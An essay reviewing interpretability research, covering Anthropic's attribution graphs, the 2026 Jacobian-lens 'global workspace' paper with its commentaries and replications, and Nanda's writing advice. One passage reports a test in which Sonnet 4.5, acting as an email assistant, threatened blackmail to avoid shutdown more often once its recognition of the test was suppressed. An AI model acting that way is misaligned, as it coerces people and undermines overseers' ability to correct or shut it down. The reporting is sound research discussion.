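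They show the effect on a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs further to make them easier to explore, tagging nodes of interest so the program would keep them. They also merged all the error nodes at each token into one. Readers who open the detailed graph behind a figure therefore see an edited version.

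### Grouping features and drawing the boxes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then uses the interface to study the example passages for each feature, gives the feature a label (which may be wrong), and groups features with similar roles.

In the Dallas graph, one feature is active on the word "capitals" and in questions about state capitals. Another responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi. They represent slightly different things, but on this prompt both seem to supply the idea of a capital, so the researchers put them in one box. Some groupings are less obvious. One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in the "say Austin" group because it promotes the word "Austin" most strongly.

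Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They grouped features because individual ones were often too specific. In one check, they wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Grouping the features is the most subjective step. Someone who expects Texas to be an intermediate step will look for features to put in a Texas box. The papers report no test of whether a second researcher would sort the features the same way. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

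The interface adds up the contributions between groups, and the researchers draw arrows for the strong ones. They usually omit features that do a basic job, such as representing that a prompt is about numbers. The six boxes also leave out a feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues often found features like this, and they don't know exactly what they do.

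### Testing the figure on the real model

So far, the figure describes the corrected copy. To test whether it also describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers changed features in the real model and recorded what happened. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not redraw the boxes to fit.

To suppress a group, they set its features to −2 times their original activations. They also ran the same question about Oakland, found the features for California, and activated those on the Dallas prompt while suppressing Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

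| Change to the model | Strength of added features | Main continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Austin (98%) |
| Suppress "Dallas" | – | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Suppress "capital" | – | Texas (66%) |
| Suppress "state" | – | Austin (91%) |
| Replace Texas with California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Replace Texas with Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Replace Texas with British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
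| Replace Texas with China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Replace Texas with the Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The replacements are the strongest evidence in the case study. If the model had only memorized "Austin" as the end of this sentence, changing the state represented inside it should not produce the new state's capital, but it did so five times. The suppression results mostly make sense too. With "capital" suppressed, the model completes the sentence as if asked which state contains Dallas.

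Readers should be careful which diagram they take numbers from. An earlier figure in the same paper explains the method with the Dallas example and includes similar-looking percentages, but according to a note in the figure, these are illustrative and not actual results.

### Whether the figure looks more complete than it is

A diagram with six boxes looks finished, and people easily drop the qualifications when they describe it. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs let them "partially trace" the steps from prompt to answer. In a summary published the same day, Willison quoted the sentence from "trace" onward, leaving out "partially".

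Anthropic's own post also simplifies the result. The paper reports a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, but the post does not mention the shortcut and presents the model as combining two facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The post does say elsewhere that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

The researchers address the worry about completeness mainly with intervention tests. These are good evidence that the boxes matter, but some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is nearly automatic. Suppose the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of the answer. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the researchers keep attention fixed during the test and A's direct effect on B comes from the same fixed weights they used to draw the arrow. A stronger test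 is whether C and the answer change as predicted, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Each intervention covers a range of layers, and the team typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also chose the strengths by trial, using negative values because setting a group to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say this is probably because the interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. The need for negative values is a sign that the boxes leave something out, since zero should be enough to remove everything the model uses to represent Texas.

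An explanation that fits one experiment can fail in another, as an arithmetic example shows. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one group of features that handles the last digit and another that handles the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the explanation because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. They reported both results and warned against reading too much into the first.

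They also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, although some of the effects were probably of the nearly automatic kind. Separately, they made the same changes to the corrected copy and the original model. The two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged increasingly in later layers.

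None of this measures how much a six-box figure leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate this, because the figures omit dull but necessary features and would score badly for that reason. The objection is fair, but without a score readers can't tell how much of the missing part is dull and how much is unexplained. The team already has a way to calculate the completeness of the pruned graph and could print it beside each figure.

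The Dallas tests are therefore enough to conclude that the model represents Texas on the way to "Austin" and that this representation affects the answer, but not that the figure is a full account of how the model answers.

### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they state that the published examples are successes. In the best-known case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for "rabbit" before it starts a line of verse that will end with that word, but the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

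Fixed attention weights cause many of the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", the 2021 framework could explain how an induction head supplies "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared before. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could count as a step backward. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose option B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

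Error nodes can also hide everything of interest. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which makes it harder to study made-up answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default and switch off when the model recognizes a name. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why those features were off. The team found these features by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin", but this requires thinking of the right comparison.

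Lindsey and colleagues rightly concluded that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

### How the team produced the figures

Ameisen told Latent Space that the team first collected the experimental results and checked that they believed them. They then worked on the illustrations, which they sketched on whiteboards before writing them in code. The interface can generate a rough grouped graph automatically, but the researchers placed the boxes and arrows in each published illustration by hand.

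Colleagues with long experience in data visualization built tools that let the other researchers do this themselves. Ameisen said he still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows".

The team put much more effort into its working interface than into the polished diagrams, though the interface is less attractive, because the team does its research there. Lindsey and colleagues count the interface among their most important advances over earlier attribution work, since the raw graphs were not much use on their own. They say a practiced researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within two hours. The interactive graphics therefore helped produce the findings.

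An interviewer suggested that figures like these would take another team about a month. Ameisen replied that two such large papers at once were not typical. He thought a later follow-up on one case study had taken colleagues a few days, including the diagram, though he had not worked on it. The Anthropic team has continued to publish short pieces of this kind, including an August 2025 "circuit vignette" on how a persona changes the model's responses.

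### The show of hands

Ameisen also explained why he thought the work was worthwhile. At a team meeting a couple of months earlier, someone had asked who was there at least partly because they had found one of these papers compelling. Everyone raised a hand, including Ameisen, who had not expected it to be unanimous.

This is weak evidence that the presentation attracts researchers, because the question went only to people who had joined, not to readers who found the format tiresome or gave up halfway through. Suppose 30 people joined after reading the papers. All 30 would raise their hands whether the papers had persuaded 30 of 100 readers or 30 of 100,000.

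People who apply to a research team have also usually read its papers, whatever those look like. The question did not separate the diagrams from the discoveries, and "at least partly" made it easy to say yes. Voting in front of colleagues who had made the diagrams probably made people more likely to say yes too. The answers do suggest that the papers reached the people the team wanted to hire, which matters to the team even if it is weak evidence about other readers.

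### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

A good way to check a new method is to use it on a mechanism people already understand. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early open model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

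Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder for this model, with 589,824 features, and wrote its own code to compute the graph. It displayed the graph in the interface Anthropic had released and skipped the manual grouping.

Many of the influential features promoted larger numbers, as expected. But one of the strongest promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Surprisingly, another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons".

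Goodfire concludes that the results replicate and validate the method's ability to discover interesting structure. That seems right for finding features, but the evidence that the graph recovers the known mechanism is mixed. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, selected the clearest ones by hand and reported no interventions. The differences from the 2023 study could therefore come from the transcoder, the choice of prompt or the way Goodfire measured each feature's effect. Goodfire acknowledges the last two possibilities.

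### Public tools and later versions

The largest obstacle for outsiders is training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and more than 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. They published guidance on training and a simplified version of the interface that lacks some of the analysis tools they use themselves.

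In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, participants in its fellowship program led the project with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosts a website for exploring the graphs. In June, Lin (2025) announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that people could generate graphs there on demand or upload their own.

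Two months later, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reported that users could also intervene on features. This brought the graphs closer to what Victor wanted from interactive articles. But users could intervene only on open models such as Qwen3 4B. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can explore the published Dallas graph but can't repeat the interventions or try the method on a new prompt.

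In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of circuit research, with replications and extensions of the method. Lindsey and Ameisen had each led one of the two original papers, so the review was not a fully independent check.

By 2026, some new work addressed known gaps in the method. Neuronpedia lists a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs, which could help with cases like "Aunt Sally". The site also has a viewer for an OpenAI model with sparse weights, a different approach that aims to make the network itself simpler. In a community project, Michael Kenney looks for small patterns of connections that recur across attribution graphs. His analysis uses the graphs as data, so it doesn't depend on anyone simplifying them into a readable figure.

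## The global workspace paper of 2026: an analogy, a viewer and published commentary

An attribution graph needs a specially trained transcoder, and readers have to learn to read the diagram. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and 15 co-authors on Anthropic's team published a method that produces a ranked list of words, a more familiar format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presented the method and argued that language models have an equivalent of the thoughts people can put into words.

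The paper's analogy comes from global workspace theory, which neuroscientists developed to explain why people are aware of only a little of what their brains do. According to the theory, many specialist systems in the brain work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read.

### Turning an activation into words

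Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one list of numbers changes when another does. Here it records how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the stream at the last layer, where the model chooses its next token:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

h_(ℓ,t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_(final,t′) is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and 1,000 sample texts. Multiplying by W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step.

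Suppose a researcher nudges the stream by 0.01 in some direction. This raises a later score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text, by 0.01 in another, and not at all in a third. The score rises by 3, 1 and 0 times the size of the nudge, an average of about 1.3. If the stream has a value of 2 in that direction, the lens adds about 2.7 to the score for "spider", before rescaling. The lens does the same for every direction and every token, then sorts the tokens by score.

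A rate from a single text would reflect both a general tendency to mention spiders and that text's topic. The average picks out words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure but is less reliable in earlier layers.

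They also changed activations to test whether the listed words affect the model's answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

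The team uses "J-space" for the set of activations that it can build from a few of these word directions. In a comment on the LessWrong post *A global workspace in language models*, a reader reported that several people found this confusing and that at least one had taken the J-space for a subspace. The word "space" makes that mistake easy, but in a subspace the sum of any two members is also a member, which isn't true of the J-space. Suppose "cat" is the direction (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and the J-space allows only one word at a time. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to it, but their sum (1, 1) does not. The paper usually allows up to 25 words at a time, and the sum of two members can likewise need more than 25.

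### Counting to five in the viewer

An early figure shows Sonnet 4.5 responding to the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." A table shows the word that the lens ranks highest at each position and layer. A heat map below it shows the ranks of words the user has pinned. Other panels list more words for one position at every layer, or for one layer at every position.

The model's answer is just the count to five. But "halfway" and "done" appear in the lists as it counts, although neither word is in the prompt or the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top, until the last few layers switch to the next word of the answer.

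Gurnee and colleagues urge readers to explore this table, a version of the one they used in their research. It teaches the method well because readers who move up through the layers at one position will see noise, then words about the task, then the next word of the output, and will understand the paper's main claim about layers without the formula.

The table is also easy to overinterpret. Every cell has a top-ranked word, even in the first third of the layers, where the lists are mostly meaningless. With 25 layers, 30 positions and ten words per list, the table would hold 7,500 words, and a reader would probably find a few suggestive ones for any text. The lists also don't show how words relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues say that even in the useful layers, some lists make no sense to them, and that they have not studied how often this happens.

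The presence of "consciousness" in the lists is not evidence that the model is conscious, but a reader who has just finished an introduction about conscious access could easily take it that way. In another experiment, the team told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lists. A prompt about introspection could bring up "consciousness" in the same way, as a related topic.

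### An analogy and its limits

The team used global workspace theory to choose which properties to test. People can report conscious information, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without it. The J-lens finds reportable representations by design, so the test of reportability was likely to succeed, but the other tests could more easily have failed.

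The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Global workspace theory predicts this difference because it separates deliberate from automatic use of the same information. A general theory that models store useful information in readable directions would not obviously predict it.

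Gurnee and colleagues state several limits to the analogy. They did not find separate specialist processors like those the theory attributes to the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers for each token. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The paper's first two figures illustrate the workspace's properties before any data appear. Their captions call them "stylized", and the results they show are tidier than those in the experiments. In one example, swapping "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as if every part of the network used the same entry. In the experiments, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) involving countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength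 of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

### The post for general readers

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the research without equations. Its best passage explains why the team changed the J-space instead of only reading it. The J-space might have been like a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. Changing a scoreboard does not change who wins, but when the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Readers with no background in the field can follow this argument and see why the experiment was necessary.

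The post is weaker on how often the swaps worked. It reports that the France-to-China swap changed all four answers tested and concludes that they all draw on one shared representation, but it does not mention the 40% success rate in the larger test.

The post also describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It says that the model threatened blackmail "some of the time" after the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. In the paper, attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%, and in most of the other runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. "Some of the time" is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean 7% or 50%.

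In a section on consciousness near the end of the post, Anthropic explains that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything. But the rest of the post refers to Claude's "thoughts" and "mind", and to words being "on its mind". This wording helps readers picture the experiments, but it also makes the disclaimer harder to remember.

### Questions that led to new experiments

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication and released their responses with the paper, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. They corresponded with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, while the paper was still changing. In their commentary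 they put later findings in italics, so readers can see which of their doubts the team later addressed.

Their main doubt was about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information seems to enter human awareness. They suggested giving the model ambiguous input to see whether it would settle abruptly on one interpretation. In the final paper, the team mixes the starting numbers for two country names, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

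input = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

In early layers, the activation moves gradually from country B to country A as α increases. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, it stays close to B and then switches sharply to A.

This looks like ignition, but the whole activation also switches, only slightly more slowly than the J-space. The model may simply settle on one reading in its middle layers, without anything special happening at the entrance to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect matches what happens in brains.

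Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the workspace's capacity. The team had found about 25 active word directions at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. In a later experiment, the model read lists of unrelated words, and the workspace held only about six of them at any point, or one or two in a single layer. So many of the 25 directions seem to be different words for the same few ideas.

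Another experiment adapted a test of self-control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Suppressing "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when it had to name a different country. This experiment would have been hard to think of without the analogy, because the test comes from research on how people override automatic responses.

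The two neuroscientists call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They also have the most to gain if their theory applies to machines. They believe that being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace, a view many researchers dispute. Dehaene discloses using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft, which is awkward because the text assesses Claude.

### How much of a workspace

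Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Their commentary breaks the phrase "global workspace" into three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Some representations are available for report, control and flexible reasoning | Strong support |
| These representations form one connected stream | Some signs, but not yet convincing |
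| The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with specialist modules that all receive its contents | Not established |

The difference matters because the lens may create some of the apparent unity. It selects directions that strongly affect later words, so their effect on many parts of the network is less surprising. These directions could act through unrelated mechanisms, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. Butlin and his co-authors would be more convinced if researchers found shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream, or that carry nearly all of its contents to other parts of the model.

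They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic research has found so far, but they remain "highly uncertain" that such models have experiences. Consciousness might require a living body, for instance, or something else that all humans have and that theories based on humans therefore leave out.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for storing intermediate results, and that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding it. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behavior that other methods would then have to check. He has no strong opinion on whether the cognitive space resembles a global workspace, and considers this the least interesting of the paper's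 claims.

Nanda also explains why the J-lens works. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before it is clear which of them it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so the logit lens may miss it. But the word may well come up later, and the J-lens counts effects on later words.

With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. He reports replicating the paper's core claims, but the individual results are mixed:

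| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Translation and spelling errors | Replicated |
| Separate blocks of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

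The last two rows include the kinds of evidence that Nanda had found most persuasive in Anthropic's paper. He suggests that his questions may have been too easy, that Qwen may be less capable, or that his team made mistakes. These explanations are all reasonable, but the case for hidden reasoning steps in Qwen is still weaker than the word "replicated" implies.

The team also found that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks. Many Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, so the lens can show ideas that would take several tokens in English. Suppressing these phrases seemed to make the model worse at recognizing puns and poems. Nanda calls this preliminary, but outsiders made a discovery with the method before the paper was public, which is a good sign for its usefulness.

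### What invited commentary adds to review

In the published commentaries, readers can see the requests for new experiments, the answers and the remaining disagreements, with names attached. Under anonymous review, readers rarely find out what the reviewers asked for. The commentaries also include a replication, as did Distill's discussion articles and the comments on *Toy Models of Superposition*. The commentators include the originators of the neuroscience theory that the paper relied on, and few machine learning conferences would have found them to review it.

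However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication or insisted on a different title. Nanda had worked with members of the team before. The acknowledgments list 16 other outside researchers who commented on earlier drafts, including Michael Graziano, who developed a rival theory of consciousness, but Anthropic did not publish their comments with the paper. A commentary from someone who rejected the whole approach would have been more useful than a second favorable one, but that criticism came after publication.

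### Readers, reproductions and critics

On the day the paper came out, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that it contains the word "conscious" more than 200 times, but noted that Anthropic stops short of calling its models conscious. In *Finding a precondition for consciousness*, a podcast discussion of the paper, the Paul Weiss lawyers Forrest and Caravello correctly describe the lens as reading what the model is poised to say, but joke that they don't know where the word "Jacobian" comes from. For readers like these, the technical name means nothing, and the comparison with consciousness makes the paper interesting. Hugging Face was more careful, explaining that it would be premature to call the J-space "conscious" even though it resembles what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning information available for report and reasoning.

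Developers took up the method quickly, helped by the code Anthropic released. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* uses the question about the spider's legs to introduce a public viewer for open models. *jspace lenses* provides ready-made lenses for five open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* adds variants that calculate the rates of change differently. *JLence* rebuilds the method from its description and runs it on a Mac, using models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

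Other attempts were less successful. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. This does not contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who had said they did not know whether small models have a workspace, though their title refers to "language models" in general. A reader commenting on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the forum version of Nanda's commentary, reported that the lens gave legible results in a test but was "not yet proven better than word counter". Such simple comparisons are useful because a list of relevant words is impressive only if counting the words in the prompt would not have produced it.

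The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the most detailed criticism, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the team reduced global workspace theory to the ability to report information and then measured that ability. If a theory equates consciousness with reportable information, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, no result could prove the theory wrong.

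This is a strong objection to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness. It is less convincing against the paper's claims about how the model works, because some of those could have turned out false. For example, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would have failed if the swap from Spanish to French had changed the language of the continued passage.

Hoel also questions the diagram in which Sonnet 4.5's layers form three clear blocks (an early block, a workspace and a final block that prepares the output). Hoel reproduces someone else's early analysis of open models, which doesn't show the same sharp blocks. Nanda's results on Qwen were also less clean, and Gurnee and colleagues mention that the boundaries are more gradual in some models and look sharper when only some of the layers are shown. The three blocks are therefore better evidence about Sonnet 4.5 than about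 language models generally.

### Whether the analogy helped

A commenter on Hoel's essay, who identifies as an AI researcher, argues that the analogy "adds no predictive content" because any network that reasons in several steps would benefit from storing intermediate results where many of its parts can use them. Nanda reaches much the same conclusion about stored results by thinking about what a network needs, and uses the plainer term "working memory".

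That explains the spider and the France-to-China results well enough, but it gives less reason to test whether the model can avoid naming a country, or whether it commits suddenly to one reading of an ambiguous word. Researchers ran those experiments because of the analogy, and they learned something new about how the J-space works in different layers, particularly from the avoidance result.

The team also predicted that if a model reasons using representations of what it might say, training it on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect should change its behavior even when nobody interrupts it. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on such reflections. On a test with fabricated software bugs, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the ethical words that training had added to the J-space brought the score back up to 0.22.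 Nanda points out that other theories could have motivated the same experiment. The prediction needs only the link between speech and reasoning, without any reference to the brain.

The analogy, then, helped researchers come up with useful experiments. Nobody has tested whether it helped other readers predict what a model would do. The press coverage and the podcast suggest that it mostly drew their attention to consciousness, the question the paper does least to answer. The term "working memory" would have conveyed the main finding with less risk of this, and the team could still have introduced global workspace theory later, with the experiments that depend on it.

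## What new interpretability researchers are told and required to write

Someone writing a first interpretability paper usually can't adapt an existing interactive viewer for readers or ask the originators of a neuroscience theory to comment, as Anthropic's team could for its global workspace paper. They may learn to write mostly from a mentor and public advice. Anthropic's team posted advice on getting started in April 2025, and Neel Nanda published the first of his posts on the research process the same month.

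Nanda's advice matters more because he also selects newcomers. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 of them through MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors.

### Reducing a project to a few claims

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda observes that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper, so authors should choose those sentences themselves. He recommends reducing a project to one to three specific claims, each with its best evidence and a reason to care about it, and moving other material to an appendix or cutting it.

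The wording of a claim has to match the evidence. One trustworthy example is enough for "we found a case where X happens", but "X generally happens" needs results from a wide range of settings. Nanda lists "X is always true" only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing guarantee of this kind in deep learning.

He suggests finding the claims by describing the project aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back. This takes a few minutes and tests whether the listener has understood, a check that Distill's review procedure never required.

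The author then expands the claims in stages, from a list of bullet points to an outline of the introduction, an outline of the whole paper, draft figures and finally prose. Nanda advises getting feedback at every stage, because a mentor can respond to an outline much faster than to eight dense pages, and the author can still easily change the structure. Distill's editors often helped too late for authors to restructure easily.

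Nanda also recommends, half jokingly, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, reasoning that each gets about the same total reading time. If 1,000 people spend a minute on the abstract, 200 spend five minutes on the introduction and 50 spend 20 minutes on the main text, each part gets 1,000 minutes of reading. This applies Olah and Carter's arithmetic to the parts of a single paper. Counting minutes undervalues the few readers who want to reproduce the work, but Nanda separately asks for full technical detail and, if possible, working code to meet their needs.

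Nanda tells authors to decide what readers should learn from a figure before choosing a type of graph, and to write captions that explain how to read it. *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, a list of advice for machine learning authors, has a stricter rule that each figure should have a single message, so a figure with several should be split. Nanda is happy to combine a few key graphs into an opening figure.

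No experiment has tested this procedure as a whole. Nanda bases it on supervising more than 20 papers, mostly in interpretability, and says he does not always follow it himself. The economics experiment by Feld and colleagues supports one part of it, since experts judged papers more favorably when editors had revised them, mostly in the titles, abstracts and introductions.

### Looking for ways the result could be false

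Authors who want a good story may be tempted to leave out results that spoil it. Nanda therefore tells them to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, and to ask whether their claim could be false even if all their evidence is true.

Nanda also advises researchers to compare a new method with a baseline, a simpler or more established method that it has to beat. Researchers naturally put more effort into their own method than into the baseline, so he asks them to make the baseline as strong as they can. When a method has several new parts, he tells them to remove one at a time to find out which ones matter. He also wants any examples they show to include some chosen at random.

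He is also wary of results that barely pass the usual statistical threshold. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05.

Nanda gives one of his own mistakes as a warning. In a study of small networks, he predicted which algorithm a network would use before he had the main evidence. The evidence seemed to confirm his prediction and he felt very confident, but later work showed that the network used a different algorithm based on the same area of mathematics. A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but a wrong theory can sometimes make successful predictions too.

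### A small finding, before and after

An invented example shows what the procedure changes. A student trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, to detect whether a forum post is about medicine. On 1,000 new posts, half of them medical, the probe is right 91% of the time. A baseline that only counts words is right 78% of the time. The student's first summary is:

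> We investigate how language models represent topics and find that probes reveal rich and robust medical knowledge.

The figure has six panels, with results for all 24 layers of the model, training curves and a scatter plot in red and green. A reader can't tell from either the summary or the figure what the student found. The revised summary is:

> A probe on layer 12 identifies medical posts with 91% accuracy, compared with 78% for a word-counting classifier. We tested one model on English posts from two forums, and we do not know whether the model uses this information when it answers.

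The new figure has two bars, one for each method, and a dashed line at 50% for guessing. It also shows how much the result could vary by chance. Treating the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.91 × 0.09/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) ≈ 0.016

so the probe's advantage of 13 points has a margin of about 3 points either way. With only 100 posts, the margin would be about 10 points, and the true advantage could plausibly be as small as 3.

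The student then looks for ways the claim could be false. Perhaps all the medical posts came from one forum and the others from another, so the probe learned to recognize the forum's style. Testing the probe on a third forum with both kinds of posts would help settle this. If accuracy fell to 80% there, the student would have to narrow the claim. The baseline may also be too weak. If a better text classifier reached 90%, the probe would still work, but there would be little reason to use it.

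The simpler figure also no longer shows that layer 12 was the best of 24, which a careful reader could have noticed in the crowded one. If the student picked that layer using the same 1,000 posts, luck probably inflated the 91%. The student should choose the layer on separate posts, explain this in the caption and keep the full chart in an appendix.

### How writing counts in selection

Nanda's stream of MATS makes writing part of the entrance test. In the August 2025 round, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then submitted a write-up with an executive summary, for which they could take up to two more hours. Nanda looked for clear writing, good choice of problems, technical skill, skepticism and pragmatism. His ideal application would teach him something new.

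About 32 applicants went on to a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Around eight of them then spent 12 weeks writing papers under Neel Nanda's supervision. The next round also began with five weeks online for about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

A good write-up gets an applicant into the online phase, but the final choice depends mostly on the sprint.

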